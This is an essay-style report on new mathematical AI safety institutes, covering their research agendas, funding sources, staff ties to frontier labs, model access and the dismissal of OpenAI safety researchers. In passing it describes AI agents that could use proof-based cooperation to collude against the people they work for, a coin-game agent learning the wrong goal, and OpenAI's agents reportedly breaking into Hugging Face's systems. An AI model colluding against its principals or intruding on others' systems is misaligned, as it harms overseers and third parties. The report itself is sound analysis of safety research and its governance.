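A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each program will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate, so S will be true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and the programs find the proof and cooperate. FairBot will not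 cooperate with an opponent that betrays it, as long as the system proves only true facts about the programs.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. The mathematician Andrew Critch studied FairBots that consider only proofs up to a fixed length and argued that they cooperate once the limit is large enough. Levine asks how large the limit has to be. If a few million symbols are enough, AI agents might one day cooperate this way, but they could also use the method to collude against the people they work for.

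Another problem is about which goal a network learns. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right instead of going to the coin, but nobody could have discovered this while the coin stayed there. Levine's version uses a one-dimensional game and a small network, and places the coin at random in a fraction ε of the training games. He asks how likely the trained network is to move right when the coin is elsewhere. Mathematicians have proved that, for linear rules, the answer depends on how the game is encoded and not on the network's random starting weights. The question is still open for ordinary small networks, even those only two neurons wide.

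Levine used AI for much of the work on his wider collection of problems. One night in July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while he slept. He then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. While checking, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version of it in Lean.

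### Whether skill in pure mathematics transfers

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) presents mathematician Xiaoyu He's argument that his profession has unusual influence over AI. He gives three reasons: mathematical breakthroughs by AI have helped speed up AI research, universities supply many of the labs' researchers, and many unsolved safety problems are "substantively mathematical".

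Singular learning theory is good evidence for the last of these reasons. The learning coefficient λ, a measure of how flat a solution is, was already known to algebraic geometers as the real log canonical threshold, so they could apply existing theorems to the subject. Another example is networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who examined the inner workings of such networks found that they used Fourier analysis, which every mathematician learns. Levine asks whether the flattest solutions to this task must use it too.

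These examples are successes, so they are little evidence of how often a mathematician who tries to move into AI safety will find a useful problem. One commenter on the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* objects that many alignment problems are either ill defined or too hard. Programs vary so much that it is difficult to prove anything general about them, so mathematicians make progress only where there is enough structure.

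The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem is reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A program in the prisoner's dilemma may need to do this. If its code leads it to betray, working out what would happen if the same code led it to cooperate is like working out what would happen if 7 were even. Somebody has to do the philosophical work of deciding what a sensible answer would look like before anyone can prove a theorem about it. A self-described working mathematician agreed with the objection.

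One of the groups at MATS selects applicants for both mathematical and philosophical skill. Its description says that fit is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". If each skill is rated from 1 to 10, an applicant with 9 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy would score 18, while one with 6 for each would score 36. By this rule of thumb, an outstanding mathematician may be a worse choice than a good one who is also skilled at philosophy.

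Levine describes a case where both are necessary. Suppose a company wants a system that recommends videos to benefit its users, but nobody defines "benefit", so the engineers measure how long people watch. Videos that make people angry can then score well. A mathematician could prove a great deal about how to maximise viewing time and still not help anyone. Levine wants mathematicians to work on the definition and the measurement, and he accepts that philosophers, economists and others must contribute too.

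AI makes this kind of judgement more important. Much of a mathematics doctorate is training in how to solve precisely stated problems, which models already do very well. Technical skill transfers to parts of safety research, but it may become less valuable there as models improve. An institute that selects mathematicians by the difficulty of the theorems they have proved could miss people with the judgement it most needs.

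### What attracts mathematicians and what puts them off

AI's progress has made many mathematicians think about changing careers. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) describes mathematicians confronting machines that surpass the most brilliant human minds. Graduate students and postdocs have the most at stake, according to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which surveyed them about their careers and use of AI. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) looked at young mathematicians' answers about whether they would stay in academic mathematics and concluded that the field is dying.

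In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician writes that colleagues are mostly afraid of losing their jobs. When the author suggested in 2025 that AI might kill everyone, they stared in disbelief. They still stare, but now they also ask what they should do. The author has persuaded about 20 friends and colleagues that the risk of such a catastrophe is above 5 per cent.

Many senior mathematicians are choosing the frontier labs instead, and the author says some of them do so without having thought about the danger for even five minutes. The author mainly hopes to persuade people not to join a lab, which seems much easier than getting them to work on alignment. An institute might therefore do some good by employing a mathematician who never proves anything useful about safety, if that person would otherwise have helped a lab build more capable models. The benefit would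 be small if the lab could easily hire somebody else.

Fear of losing one's job also doesn't reliably predict who will enjoy the work. AI agents prove theorems at Resolution and RESI too, so a mathematician who is unhappy because AI proves theorems faster may be unhappy there for the same reason.

Other mathematicians are angry with the AI companies. In September 2026, at least 771 people signed the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which called on students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to abandon a competition planned for the end of October. Participants would prompt language models to solve open research problems, using $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first people to sign the letter were Caltech doctoral students, and Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, soon joined them. LAist covered the dispute in *Caltech students organized a 'Mathathon'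 sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The signatories accuse the companies of using mathematics as advertising. When a company announces a hasty result, mathematicians have to check and explain it without pay or credit, and others who were close to proving the same thing may have to give up their projects. Undergraduates in the competition might not be able to verify what the models produce, and the signatories fear that taking part could damage the students' reputations. They also argue that forty hours is too short to understand a problem deeply, solve it and communicate the solution.

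This anger extends well beyond Caltech. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, an open letter released in June partly because AI-generated results were causing confusion about what had been proved (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Mathematicians need to act*, the blogger tasmin describes feeling shock and then anger on waking to the news that an OpenAI model had settled a well-known problem in group theory. The post asks mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future. OpenAI has since pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation (Euronews, 2026).

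The Caltech letter does not mention AI safety, and an institute outside the companies could appeal to people who signed it. But some of its complaints could also apply to the institutes. The signatories say that no reasonable future for mathematics is one where every researcher receives $20,000 in AI credits to prove a result, and Resolution spent more than six times that on agents for its Lean library. MAISI plans to publish some work without waiting for peer review, so other people will have to find the mistakes. Resolution has a partial defence, because the theorem was already known, so nobody lost credit for discovering it, and a computer checked the translation, which avoided the need to check the steps by hand. Strict opponents of the companies may still object that the institutes use the companies' models, and that MAISI's scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, went to work at OpenAI.

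### Pay and competition for senior people

Academic fellowships in AI safety pay about as much as other postdoctoral posts. If a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents, the Fields fellowships pay roughly $50,000 to $65,000 a year. The University at Albany lists the Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety at $80,000 a year for up to three years, plus $10,000 for costs such as travel and computing. The London residency lasts only six weeks, but its stipend is equivalent to $52,000 to $130,000 a year.

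Resolution says that it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but will not match the shares that frontier labs offer. The difference can be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab and Resolution both offer a salary of $300,000, and the lab adds shares worth $1 million, paid out over four years. A researcher who chose Resolution would give up $250,000 a year, and twice as much if the lab's value doubled. Resolution therefore also has to offer something that a lab does not, such as the freedom to work on theory. For a professor, the biggest loss may be tenure, which Murfet gave up to work at Timaeus. MAISI's participants can keep their university posts.

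The institutes compete for mathematicians less than their plans suggest. A professor could spend a semester at MAISI one year and visit a RESI working group the next, whereas Resolution wants permanent staff. Competition will probably be strongest for the few people who already know both the mathematics and the safety problems. Such a person could direct research at Resolution, lead a working group at RESI, teach newcomers at MAISI or supervise fellows at MATS.

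Suppose there are 20 such people and each trains two newcomers a year. If ten of them join an organisation that does no training, the number of newcomers falls from 40 a year to 20. MAISI might be affected most, because nearly all its participants will need teachers. Resolution has said it wants good relations with organisations that focus on training. It could help them by letting its senior staff teach for a few weeks a year, which would cost much less than hiring beginners itself.

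The value of training newcomers depends on when superintelligence arrives. A newcomer who needs two years to become productive would do one year of useful work if superintelligence is three years away, but eight if it is ten years away, and could teach others in the meantime. Resolution's founders expect superintelligence soon, which is consistent with their preference for experienced people. If it arrives later than they forecast, Resolution will want to hire people in 2032 who could not find a supervisor as students in 2026.

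## What independence means: money and staff

A researcher who joins one of the institutes instead of a lab usually gives up money and gains some independence. Independence can refer to who pays for the research, who employs the researchers before, during and after their time at the institute, who controls access to the AI systems they study, or who can stop them from publishing. An organisation may be independent in one of these ways but not another. For example, a nonprofit might take no money from AI companies but study a model that it can use only with the developer's permission. A tenured professor might publish whatever she likes but run her laboratory on a company's grant.

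These kinds of control affect one another. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that the company's review of papers before publication "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Few people want to spend a lot of time on work that may never be published. Money and jobs can have the same effect. Researchers may avoid a project because they expect a funder to dislike it, even if the funder has not forbidden it.

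### Who pays for the institutes

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest known funder of the new institutes. It has long had links with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time and count the dangers of AI among their priorities. It is Resolution's only initial funder and has promised it $160 million. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

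According to Pirate Wires (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant to Resolution "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account of the movement, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 at roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million of that went to what the foundation classes as long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety. Resolution's grant is about a third of that $490 million, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

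Neither condition on the $52 million depends on what the research finds. The founders say they can also use the grant to look for evidence that alignment is hard. A proof that some popular method cannot work would therefore not put the money at risk. But the conditions give Resolution a reason to hire quickly, which could lead it to take people it would otherwise have turned down.

The foundation approved the grant in six weeks, which left outside experts little time to examine the plan. A foundation that moves this fast has to rely heavily on its own judgement of the people involved.

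Hemmadi reports that MAISI started with US$10 million from Coefficient Giving. The foundation has therefore promised a total of $170 million to two of the three institutes. If it lost interest in mathematical approaches, both would need new donors at the same time and would probably ask the same people. Because the same foundation chose to back both, the existence of two institutes is also weaker evidence that the general approach is promising.

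The Edward Charles Foundation hosts RESI, which accepts gifts from the public. The donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, lists two donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet, but not how much they gave or where they work. The list helps a little, but readers can't tell from it alone how much RESI relies on either donor or whether either has a financial interest in an AI company.

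### Company money for outside research

AI companies also pay for research they do not run. The largest example in alignment is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its first backers included government bodies in Britain and Canada, several charities, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and helped bring the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21 per cent of the total and nearly half of what the fund has gained since its launch.

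The AI Security Institute runs the selection. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants.

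OpenAI says its money does not influence this process and only lets the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI's contribution would pay for 11 projects at £500,000 each.

This arrangement protects researchers more than a direct company grant would, because they apply and report to a government institute. It also seems to allow work that a company selling AI agents would have little reason to commission. LawZero, for instance, received a grant for what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible.

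Other projects are closer to what an AI lab might want. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are developing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Today's methods produce strong models, but when many solutions fit the data, developers struggle to predict which one training will reach. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, what happens if designers make an AI system forget some of what it has learned. People usually cannot choose to forget, so economists have had less reason to analyse deliberate forgetting.

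The protection may weaken in later rounds. Reviewers had already vetted projects when OpenAI joined, so OpenAI could hardly have shaped the criteria for that round. But the AI Security Institute plans further rounds and would presumably like its backers to give again. Everyone involved in choosing projects would know that a fund of the same size would lose a fifth of its money if OpenAI withdrew.

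Company money has also reached mathematicians who do not work on safety. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic are jointly supporting it with money and other resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contributing $5 million and that the announcements gave no separate figure for Anthropic. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), puts Anthropic's contribution at $5 million too, including money, computing and access to Claude.

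Mathematicians will apply to the Simons Foundation, which oversees the awards. The money will support workshops, conferences and other activities where they can assess results produced with AI and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI is helping to fund people who may judge its papers, but the foundation's control of the awards makes it harder for OpenAI to choose reviewers who favour it.

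A company that funds research can influence which subjects are studied even when somebody else chooses every recipient. Euronews quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", which is an objection to the subject of the research. If a lab offers $5 million for checking AI-written proofs and nothing for studying whether companies should release so many of them, more mathematicians will do the checking. Similarly, a fund for making advanced AI safe may have excellent reviewers and still do little for someone who wants to study how to stop such AI from being developed.

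### Gifts that depend on AI shares

Resolution's founders expect far more money to reach AI safety through the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and through owners of Anthropic shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the listing made multimillionaires or billionaires of some employees with ties to effective altruism. Jacobin values the company at around $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic's shareholders gave away 1 per cent of that, the total would be $15 billion, almost 18 times what Coefficient Giving granted in 2025.

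In a larger estimate, Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. The figure assumes that both OpenAI and Anthropic go public, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it is only a projection.

Stan thinks this is a problem because outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought it in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If future grants like this come from AI shares, the investigators' budgets will rise and fall with the value of the companies they investigate.

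A made-up case shows how this could affect a mathematical institute. Suppose a donor owns $10 billion of shares in a lab and gives away 5 per cent of their value each year, or $500 million. Some of that goes to an institute with a budget of $40 million. The institute proves that the lab's main method of supervising its models will fail on more capable ones, regulators delay the next model, and the shares fall by a fifth. The donor's giving drops by $100 million a year, which is two and a half times the institute's budget, and much of the loss may fall on other safety organisations. The institute's directors could foresee this loss, so they might hesitate to publish even if nobody threatened them.

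The link between share prices and safety funding also has an advantage. AI companies tend to be worth most when investors expect rapid progress, which is when safety research is most urgent. If progress stalled, the field would have less money but more time. The worst case is an accident that frightens investors, because funding would then fall just as the need for research became obvious.

How long the link lasts depends on how long donors keep their shares. A donor who sells them and buys government bonds can pay for the same research with money that no longer depends on the lab's share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, and that many employees seemed to think the company was undervalued. If they still think so now that the shares trade publicly, the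 link could last for years.

Some nonprofits have already lost money by relying on one source of new wealth. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was once the best-known effective altruist, collapsed in 2022 because of fraud. Charities lost grants they had counted on from its foundation, and some had to return money they had already received. Transformer reports the argument that gifts from Anthropic's staff are safer because the company has a real product and revenue, and because nobody could reclaim a donation of honestly earned shares even if the whole industry later failed. This is a good answer to the fear of having to repay grants, but it does not address the influence donors may have while their shares are still valuable.

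### Where the staff come from and where they may go

Each of the three institutes has a leader with a past or present connection to a frontier lab. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start RESI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then DeepMind, and was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute before he went to Resolution.

Jacob Tsimerman's position is less clear. He took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI weeks before he announced MAISI. Be Giant wrote in September that he was shifting his focus from his earlier mathematics to the institute. Neither Be Giant nor Hemmadi says whether he has left OpenAI or will do both jobs at once.

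If he left OpenAI after a few weeks, his case resembles Kalai's. If he works for both, OpenAI employs the person with the most influence over MAISI's research, and he may learn things at the company that he cannot tell the people he directs. He would also have to decide what to do if a MAISI working group found a serious flaw in a method that OpenAI was about to use. MAISI's participants choose their own problems, which limits how much such a conflict could affect the institute's research.

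Former employees of an AI company often still have friends there and habits of thought they formed there, and some still own shares. An institute's founder who holds $5 million in a lab's stock would lose $1 million if the price fell by a fifth. Shares are the easiest of these ties to deal with, because the founder can sell them or at least disclose them. Habits of thought, such as assuming that developers will always train models roughly as they do now, are harder to change.

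Some researchers will work at an institute while employed by a lab. RESI expects visitors to keep it connected to frontier labs. If a lab keeps paying a visitor's salary, it remains the visitor's employer during and after the stay. This may be fine for a visitor helping to build a mechanism, but it would be less suitable for one deciding whether RESI should publish a result that makes their employer look careless.

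MAISI's participants are faculty members with university posts to go back to, so their careers depend neither on MAISI nor on a lab. A tenured professor can annoy Coefficient Giving, OpenAI or the scientific director without losing their job. Resolution's employees have less protection, because one foundation's grant pays their salaries and the obvious alternative employers are the labs. A researcher who expects to apply to a lab later has some reason not to embarrass it.

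People also move from funders to labs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Her brother, Dario Amodei, runs the company. These ties make the foundation that funded Resolution and MAISI less remote from the labs than a government research council would be, but they don't show that Anthropic influenced the grants.

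Another person who made this move discussed the conflict openly in the forum post *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*. The writer planned to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lost value, and to be able to afford to leave, but admitted to "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why anyone in that position would accept shares at all. The reader argued that, as a basic precaution, someone whose job includes evaluating the character of Anthropic's models should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. The objection is sound, and it also applies to people at the institutes who own shares in a lab.

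### Whether money and careers bias research

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and would rather see humanists lead. Jacob Davis, writing in *Jacobin*, argues that money for AI safety mostly circulates among people who already share the donors' outlook, and that much of the research, including interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, has made AI models more capable without making them safe.

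The best evidence that funding can bias research comes from medicine. A 2017 review of drug and medical device studies by the research network Cochrane found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions favourable to the product. The reviewers could not explain this difference with standard checks of a study's quality, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random. A sponsored trial may follow the usual rules and still compare a new drug with a weak rival, or stress the outcomes on which the drug did well.

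A lab's funding of its own safety team most resembles a drug manufacturer's funding of research on its own drugs, because the lab makes the product and pays for the research on it. The resemblance is weaker for OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, and for a future donor whose fortune is in a lab's shares. Coefficient Giving is not in a drug manufacturer's position, because it does not sell AI models.

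A computer can check a proof regardless of who paid for it, but the medical evidence suggests that this sort of bias enters through choices that such checks do not cover. A theorist chooses what to prove, how to define safety and which assumptions to allow. Suppose one researcher proves that a training method is safe if its human judges make only random mistakes, and another proves that it is unsafe if they make systematic ones. Both theorems may be correct, but a company would rather quote the first, and a researcher who hopes for that company's support may never try to prove the second.

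Funders can also have non-financial biases. A foundation that believes AI could destroy humanity will tend to support researchers who agree, and those researchers may be slow to notice evidence against that view. Some of effective altruism's opponents in American politics make this complaint. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to eNCA.

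Sacks and Williams are worried about opposite errors. If funders' shares in AI companies bias safety research, it would be likely to understate the danger or at least avoid calling for a halt, whereas bias from funders' beliefs would be likely to make it exaggerate the danger. Both pressures could exist at once, and they would not necessarily cancel out. Researchers might talk a great deal about catastrophe in general but seldom criticise the company their donors hold shares in.

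So far Resolution does not fit that description well. In its announcement of the grant, it says that AI developers are building "the dangerous object" very fast and calls this bad. Irving has said publicly that AI development should slow down now. These statements risk less than publishing a result that would cost a donor money. No institute has yet had occasion to publish such a result.

### How an institute can protect itself

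A firm grant lets researchers ignore their funder's opinion while the money lasts. If Resolution had 60 staff and spent $600,000 a year on each, including computing, its firm $108 million would last three years. The conditional $52 million would extend this to almost four and a half. Researchers would feel little pressure in the first year and much more in the last, when their managers were writing the next application. A foundation can reduce this pressure by deciding on renewal well before the money runs out, or by promising a final year of funding if it decides not to renew.

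Having several funders helps more in the long run. Resolution wants to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has shown some success. Donors like to see results, so that order is understandable, but it means a single foundation will have paid for the period in which Resolution chooses its staff and main questions.

The number of funders matters less than whether they would all leave for the same reason. Suppose five donors each give an institute $8 million a year. If one leaves because a paper offended them, the institute has to replace a fifth of its budget. But if all five hold shares in the same lab and give in proportion to the share price, the institute loses $20 million at once when the price halves. A government grant, a gift from someone with no AI shares and a contribution from Coefficient Giving would be safer than five gifts from employees of one company. The Alignment Project's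 backers are similarly varied and include public bodies, charities and competing companies.

Disclosing donors lets readers allow for conflicts of interest, though it does not remove them. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, including Open Philanthropy, the Thiel Foundation, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. It also lists two anonymous cryptocurrency investors, about whom readers can conclude very little. Even a donor's name may not reveal a conflict, because someone who made a fortune from Skype or cryptocurrency could have later invested part of it in an AI company. The list would be more useful if it showed whether each large donor has a substantial holding in a frontier lab.

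Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with government departments and with AI companies such as Google. It discloses this in *our funding* and publishes the questions it asks itself before agreeing to work with someone. An institute with lab employees among its visitors could similarly list who pays each visitor and which decisions that visitor takes no part in.

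People who have worked at labs also bring knowledge that an institute would struggle to get otherwise. Beth Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments through experiments at OpenAI, and Kalai worked on consensus sampling and the theorem about hallucination while he was there. A theorist who has seen how a lab trains its models is more likely to notice that an assumption is unrealistic, or that no engineer would accept a method that makes training ten times slower. OpenAI argues that some alignment research depends on access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. An institute that refused to hire anyone from a lab would be more independent, but its theorems would probably be less useful.

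This is a strong argument for hiring former lab employees, but a weaker one for letting people work at a lab and the institute at the same time. Kalai still knew about training models after he resigned. A current employee's knowledge is more recent, which matters when methods change every few months, but current employees can share it as visitors without directing the institute.

How much a conflict of interest matters also depends on what an institute does. Anyone can check the steps of a theorem that a researcher with shares in an AI lab proves in Lean, and argue about its assumptions, but outsiders can't see most of the judgement behind the same researcher's advice to a government on whether to delay a model. Besides technical research, RESI wants to influence policy, regulation and enforcement, so it will need stricter rules about who speaks for it on those subjects than about who may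 join a cryptography working group.

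## Model access, confidentiality and freedom to speak

An institute that takes no money from AI companies may still need access to their models, and those companies can attach conditions to it. Researchers employed by an AI company already have access, but they cannot freely publish what they learn.

### The argument for each choice

Resolution's founders considered joining a lab and decided to stay outside. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

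1. Research may find only obstacles to alignment, which would be bad news for the labs.
2. It is easier to publicise bad news from outside a lab.
3. Inside a lab, urgent safety work on current models draws researchers into a few similar projects.
4. People who want to try other approaches, and to speak freely about the results, should therefore work outside.

Jacob Tsimerman made the opposite choice in July 2026, when he announced that he was going to OpenAI. According to Sarah Rieger's report for the news site BetaKit, he sees AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks that, for him, the best place to work on it is directly within a machine learning lab. Resolution's founders name three things that would have been easier inside a lab, and together these make a good argument for his choice:

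1. A lab's staff can use its most capable models, including ones that nobody outside has.
2. The lab already protects those models, so its researchers do not have to build their own security.
3. Its staff can see how it trains them.
4. Safety research that depends on these things will therefore go better inside a lab.

The two arguments apply to different research, so they conflict less than they seem to. Resolution's founders themselves write that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to tackle some problems.

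Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers should leave the labs for governments or nonprofits. He argues that the labs have so many of them that each adds less than they would elsewhere, and that if one left, colleagues would pick up much of their work. He accepts that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

This reasoning applies better to someone on a large monitoring team than to a theorist, because Irving also says that the labs do hardly any theory. If a team's output grew with the square root of its size, the 101st member would add about 0.05 units and the fifth about 0.24. A lab's first few theorists might therefore be very useful to it, as long as it let them keep doing theory.

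Irving doubts that it would. He thinks the labs used to dismiss theory and now say they want it, but still do very little because they have learned from the whole history of machine learning that experiments work. The theorem about hallucination came from OpenAI, so a lab can support some theory, though Kalai, its first author, has since left the company.

### Which research needs a frontier model

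Irving describes three ways to learn about superintelligence before it exists. Researchers can experiment on the most advanced models they have, design a small experiment that captures one expected problem, or write a mathematical model. Only the first requires a frontier model.

| Research | What it needs | Where an outsider can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem about an idealised system | Nothing from a lab | Anywhere |
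| A small experiment on one expected problem | A small model that the researcher can train | Freely downloadable models |
| Estimating a learning coefficient | A model's weights and suitable data | Downloadable models, or models the institute trains |
| Automating theory | The strongest possible AI agents | Paid access to released models, or an agreement with a lab |
| Checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a lab's model | Details of how the lab trains it | Only the lab |

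Theorists can sometimes study a simplified version of a lab's complicated methods. Irving says a lab may have thousands of ways of getting a model to generate its own training data. He would like a theory of a basic loop, in which a model trains on ordinary text, generates new data, trains on that and repeats. One test would be whether the loop reproduces an effect that researchers have seen in experiments. They trained a model to show a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model then showed the same preference. If the loop explains this effect, theorists can study it without seeing any lab's methods.

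Irving's interviewer suggested that experiments on personas would be easier in a lab, since the results may depend on how much further training a model receives. Irving replied that some of the important papers had used only small, freely available models.

To estimate a learning coefficient, a researcher has to change a model's weights directly, which a subscriber who can only exchange text with the model cannot do. The researcher also needs data like the data the model was trained on and, to follow the coefficient through training, copies of the model saved along the way. Many downloadable models come with neither. For a lab's own model, the researcher could write the estimation program and the lab could run it. The lab would share only one number for each saved copy, from which a competitor could learn little, but the researcher would have to trust the lab to run the program properly.

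Automated theory depends most on the strength of the models. Anthropic's internal model, for example, refuted the 3SUM hypothesis without the old notes that public models needed. If the leading models became twice as efficient at theory every three months, as they have at choosing experiments, an institute that got each new model six months late would have agents a quarter as efficient as those of the lab that built it.

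Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage when checking whether a theorem applies to a real system. The designers of prover-estimator debate, for example, recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. A lab employee could look up how often the lab does this, but an outsider would have to ask. Tsimerman's position is therefore strong for turning theorems into working methods but weak for proving them.

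### Security and leverage

Resolution's founders expect some of the best models not to be widely available for long periods after labs develop them. Labs may refuse to share these models with organisations that have not invested heavily in security. Their caution is justified because each extra copy makes theft more likely. If a lab gave copies of a model to ten outside groups, and each had a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent. Keeping the weights on the lab's own servers and letting outsiders use the model remotely is safer, although a thief who broke into an outsider's account could still use the model. The founders add that others besides the lab might also decide who gets access.

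A lab that grants access can also withdraw it. If an institute runs its agents on an unreleased model and then proves that the lab's oversight method will fail, the lab could decline to renew the institute's access, citing security reasons, without disputing the proof. Outsiders could not easily tell whether those were the real reasons.

A lab could also weaken a model without telling its users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic planned to do this to researchers who used Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development, but changed course. The mathematical institutes do not train competing models, but research on training models safely can closely resemble research on training them well. Lean would still reject a weakened model's false proofs, but the model might fail to find a valid proof, and the institute might conclude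 that the problem was too hard.

An institute can reduce its dependence on any one AI company by using models from several and keeping a downloadable model in reserve. It can also ask for a contract that lets the company end access only after a security breach. But neither precaution helps much if a project needs a particular company's weights or training records.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers inside a lab have better access but also a duty of confidentiality. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 1 October 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that three employees had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures and broken its trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly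 shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online statements, both covered in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

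OpenAI disputes this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not explain in detail what the researchers had done wrong.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. But on either account, a safety researcher can lose their job over how they share information with people outside the company. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has discouraged others from speaking freely. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who are unsure of the rules tend to say less than the rules allow.

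### What insiders and outsiders can say

Some lab employees criticise the industry in public. In July, Tsimerman welcomed an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. Unlike a general opinion of this kind, a specific finding about a company's model often reveals confidential information.

Resolution's premise that bad news is easier to publicise from outside is therefore most convincing for findings that depend on confidential facts, but outsiders seldom have those facts. If Resolution proved that a certain kind of oversight fails, a lab could reply that its own version differs in ways it cannot disclose. An employee might know the reply was false but not be free to say so.

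A general theorem avoids much of this difficulty, because it relies on no confidential information and anyone can check it. Resolution's founders wrote at launch that they "might need to yell", but Irving now thinks this wrongly suggested they would do so only at the end. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles regularly and celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this. Some of their most famous results show that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

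An institute that is free to share bad news may still need a government's help to get others to act on it. At the AI Security Institute, Irving found that other governments paid more attention to research by nonprofits such as METR when that institute presented it alongside its own.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

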